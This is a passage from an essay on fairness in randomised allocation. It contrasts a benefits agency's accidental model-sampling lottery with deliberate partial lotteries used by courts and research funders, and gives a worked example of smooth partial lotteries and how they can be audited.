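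The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that weighted lotteries can be very unfair. In a version of the objection that Jain and colleagues discuss, a patient with a 1 percent chance of survival could win a kidney over one with a 99 percent chance. They therefore suggest a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots for the rest among people near the cutoff. They tested this on Swiss data about unemployed people, where the aim was to give scarce help to those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Drawing lots for half the places made the selection only 0.8 percent less accurate.

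This argument does not justify the benefits agency's single draw. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials because each defendant deserves a judgment on the facts, not a comparison with other defendants. The same reasoning applies to a benefit that the law grants to everyone who qualifies, since approving one applicant takes nothing from another. That reasoning does not apply to a training course with 50 places and 200 suitable applicants.

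Even for the training course, sampling from a model would be a poor lottery. The approval probability measures how often the model approves an applicant, which may not match the strength of that applicant's claim. The agency can also change this probability by adjusting the temperature. Separate draws also do not select a fixed number of people. If all 200 applicants had p = 0.25, the number of approvals would average 50 but often be above 56 or below 44.

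### Has the applicant been given a reason?

A person who loses by chance can complain that nobody had a reason to refuse her. Creel and Hellman (2022) consider this complaint about lenders and employers in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They reply that an organisation can have a reason to hold a lottery, such as believing that it is the fairest way to share out loans or jobs. The loser can understand that reason even if she disagrees with it.

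The benefits agency cannot give this reply, because it did not intend to run a lottery and its letter gives only the model's reasons for refusing. Samaha sees something similar in courts, where judges give full reasons for a ruling even if the random choice of judge determined it.

Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. In their view, the serious harm comes when the same arbitrary rule shuts a person out across a whole sector. But they limit this argument to fields without set criteria, and they accept that announced criteria can create obligations. A private employer may be free to choose on a whim, but a benefits agency has to apply the criteria in the law.

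### Coin flips in court

Judges have punished colleagues who decided cases by chance. Samaha describes how Helen Brown, a family judge in Michigan, had to decide whether two children should spend Christmas Eve with their father or their grandparents. Brown found the arguments equally compelling and ordered a coin flip, which the father won. The state's highest court censured her, although she also faced a second charge. In New York, a disciplinary commission barred a judge from office for tossing a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail.

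Samaha thinks the ideal number of such lotteries is probably not zero, and that Brown's decision deserved encouragement more than rebuke. But he finds a general ban understandable. A lottery is so easy to run that careless judges might use it to clear their dockets, while a ban may push them to work harder on difficult cases. A benefits agency faces the same temptation, because a model will produce a confident answer for any file in seconds.

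Samaha also points out that a coin flip conflicts with the burden of proof, which requires a party to show that something is more likely than not. A coin flip gives each side an even chance whatever the evidence. When the evidence on a benefits file is evenly balanced, the law may therefore already determine who should win.

Courts allow chance in one kind of ruling, the division of jointly owned land. In some US states, a judge can split the land into plots of roughly equal value and assign them to the owners by lot. The owners have similar claims, and they can trade plots afterwards.

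### Holding a lottery on purpose

Research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy, already use partial lotteries to award grants (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026, *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*). Funders usually accept the best proposals, reject the weakest, and give those in between an equal chance. This spares reviewers long arguments over tiny differences in quality.

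The boundaries between the groups create a new problem. Goldberg and colleagues found, in real review data, that changing one review by a single point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3. Their alternative makes the chance rise steadily with the score:

chance = slope × score + constant, cut off at 0 and 1

The organisation chooses the slope, then sets the constant so that the candidates' chances add up to the number of places. In the paper's example, four candidates compete for two places, the slope is 2 and the constant is −0.6. Scores of 0.4 and 0.7 give chances of 0.2 and 0.8, while the weakest candidate has no chance of a place and the strongest is certain to get one.

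One random number u, between 0 and 1, can then select exactly two winners. The organisation lays the four chances end to end along a line from 0 to 2, in an order fixed beforehand, and picks the candidates whose stretches contain u and u + 1. If the order runs from weakest to strongest, u = 0.62 selects the third and fourth candidates, and u = 0.11 selects the second and fourth.

An auditor can check the random step of this lottery with a pocket calculator, without replaying a model. The agency registers the scores, the slope and the order of the list before a beacon supplies u. Each applicant can also learn the exact odds.

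If a model produces the scores, the agency still has to prevent officials from rerunning it, for example by fixing the number of scoring runs and recording them all. But officials gain less from a small change in a score than they would under the usual design. With a slope of 2, raising a friend's score by 0.05 increases the friend's chance by at most ten percentage points, whereas crossing a boundary between groups under the usual design could raise it from zero to one in three.
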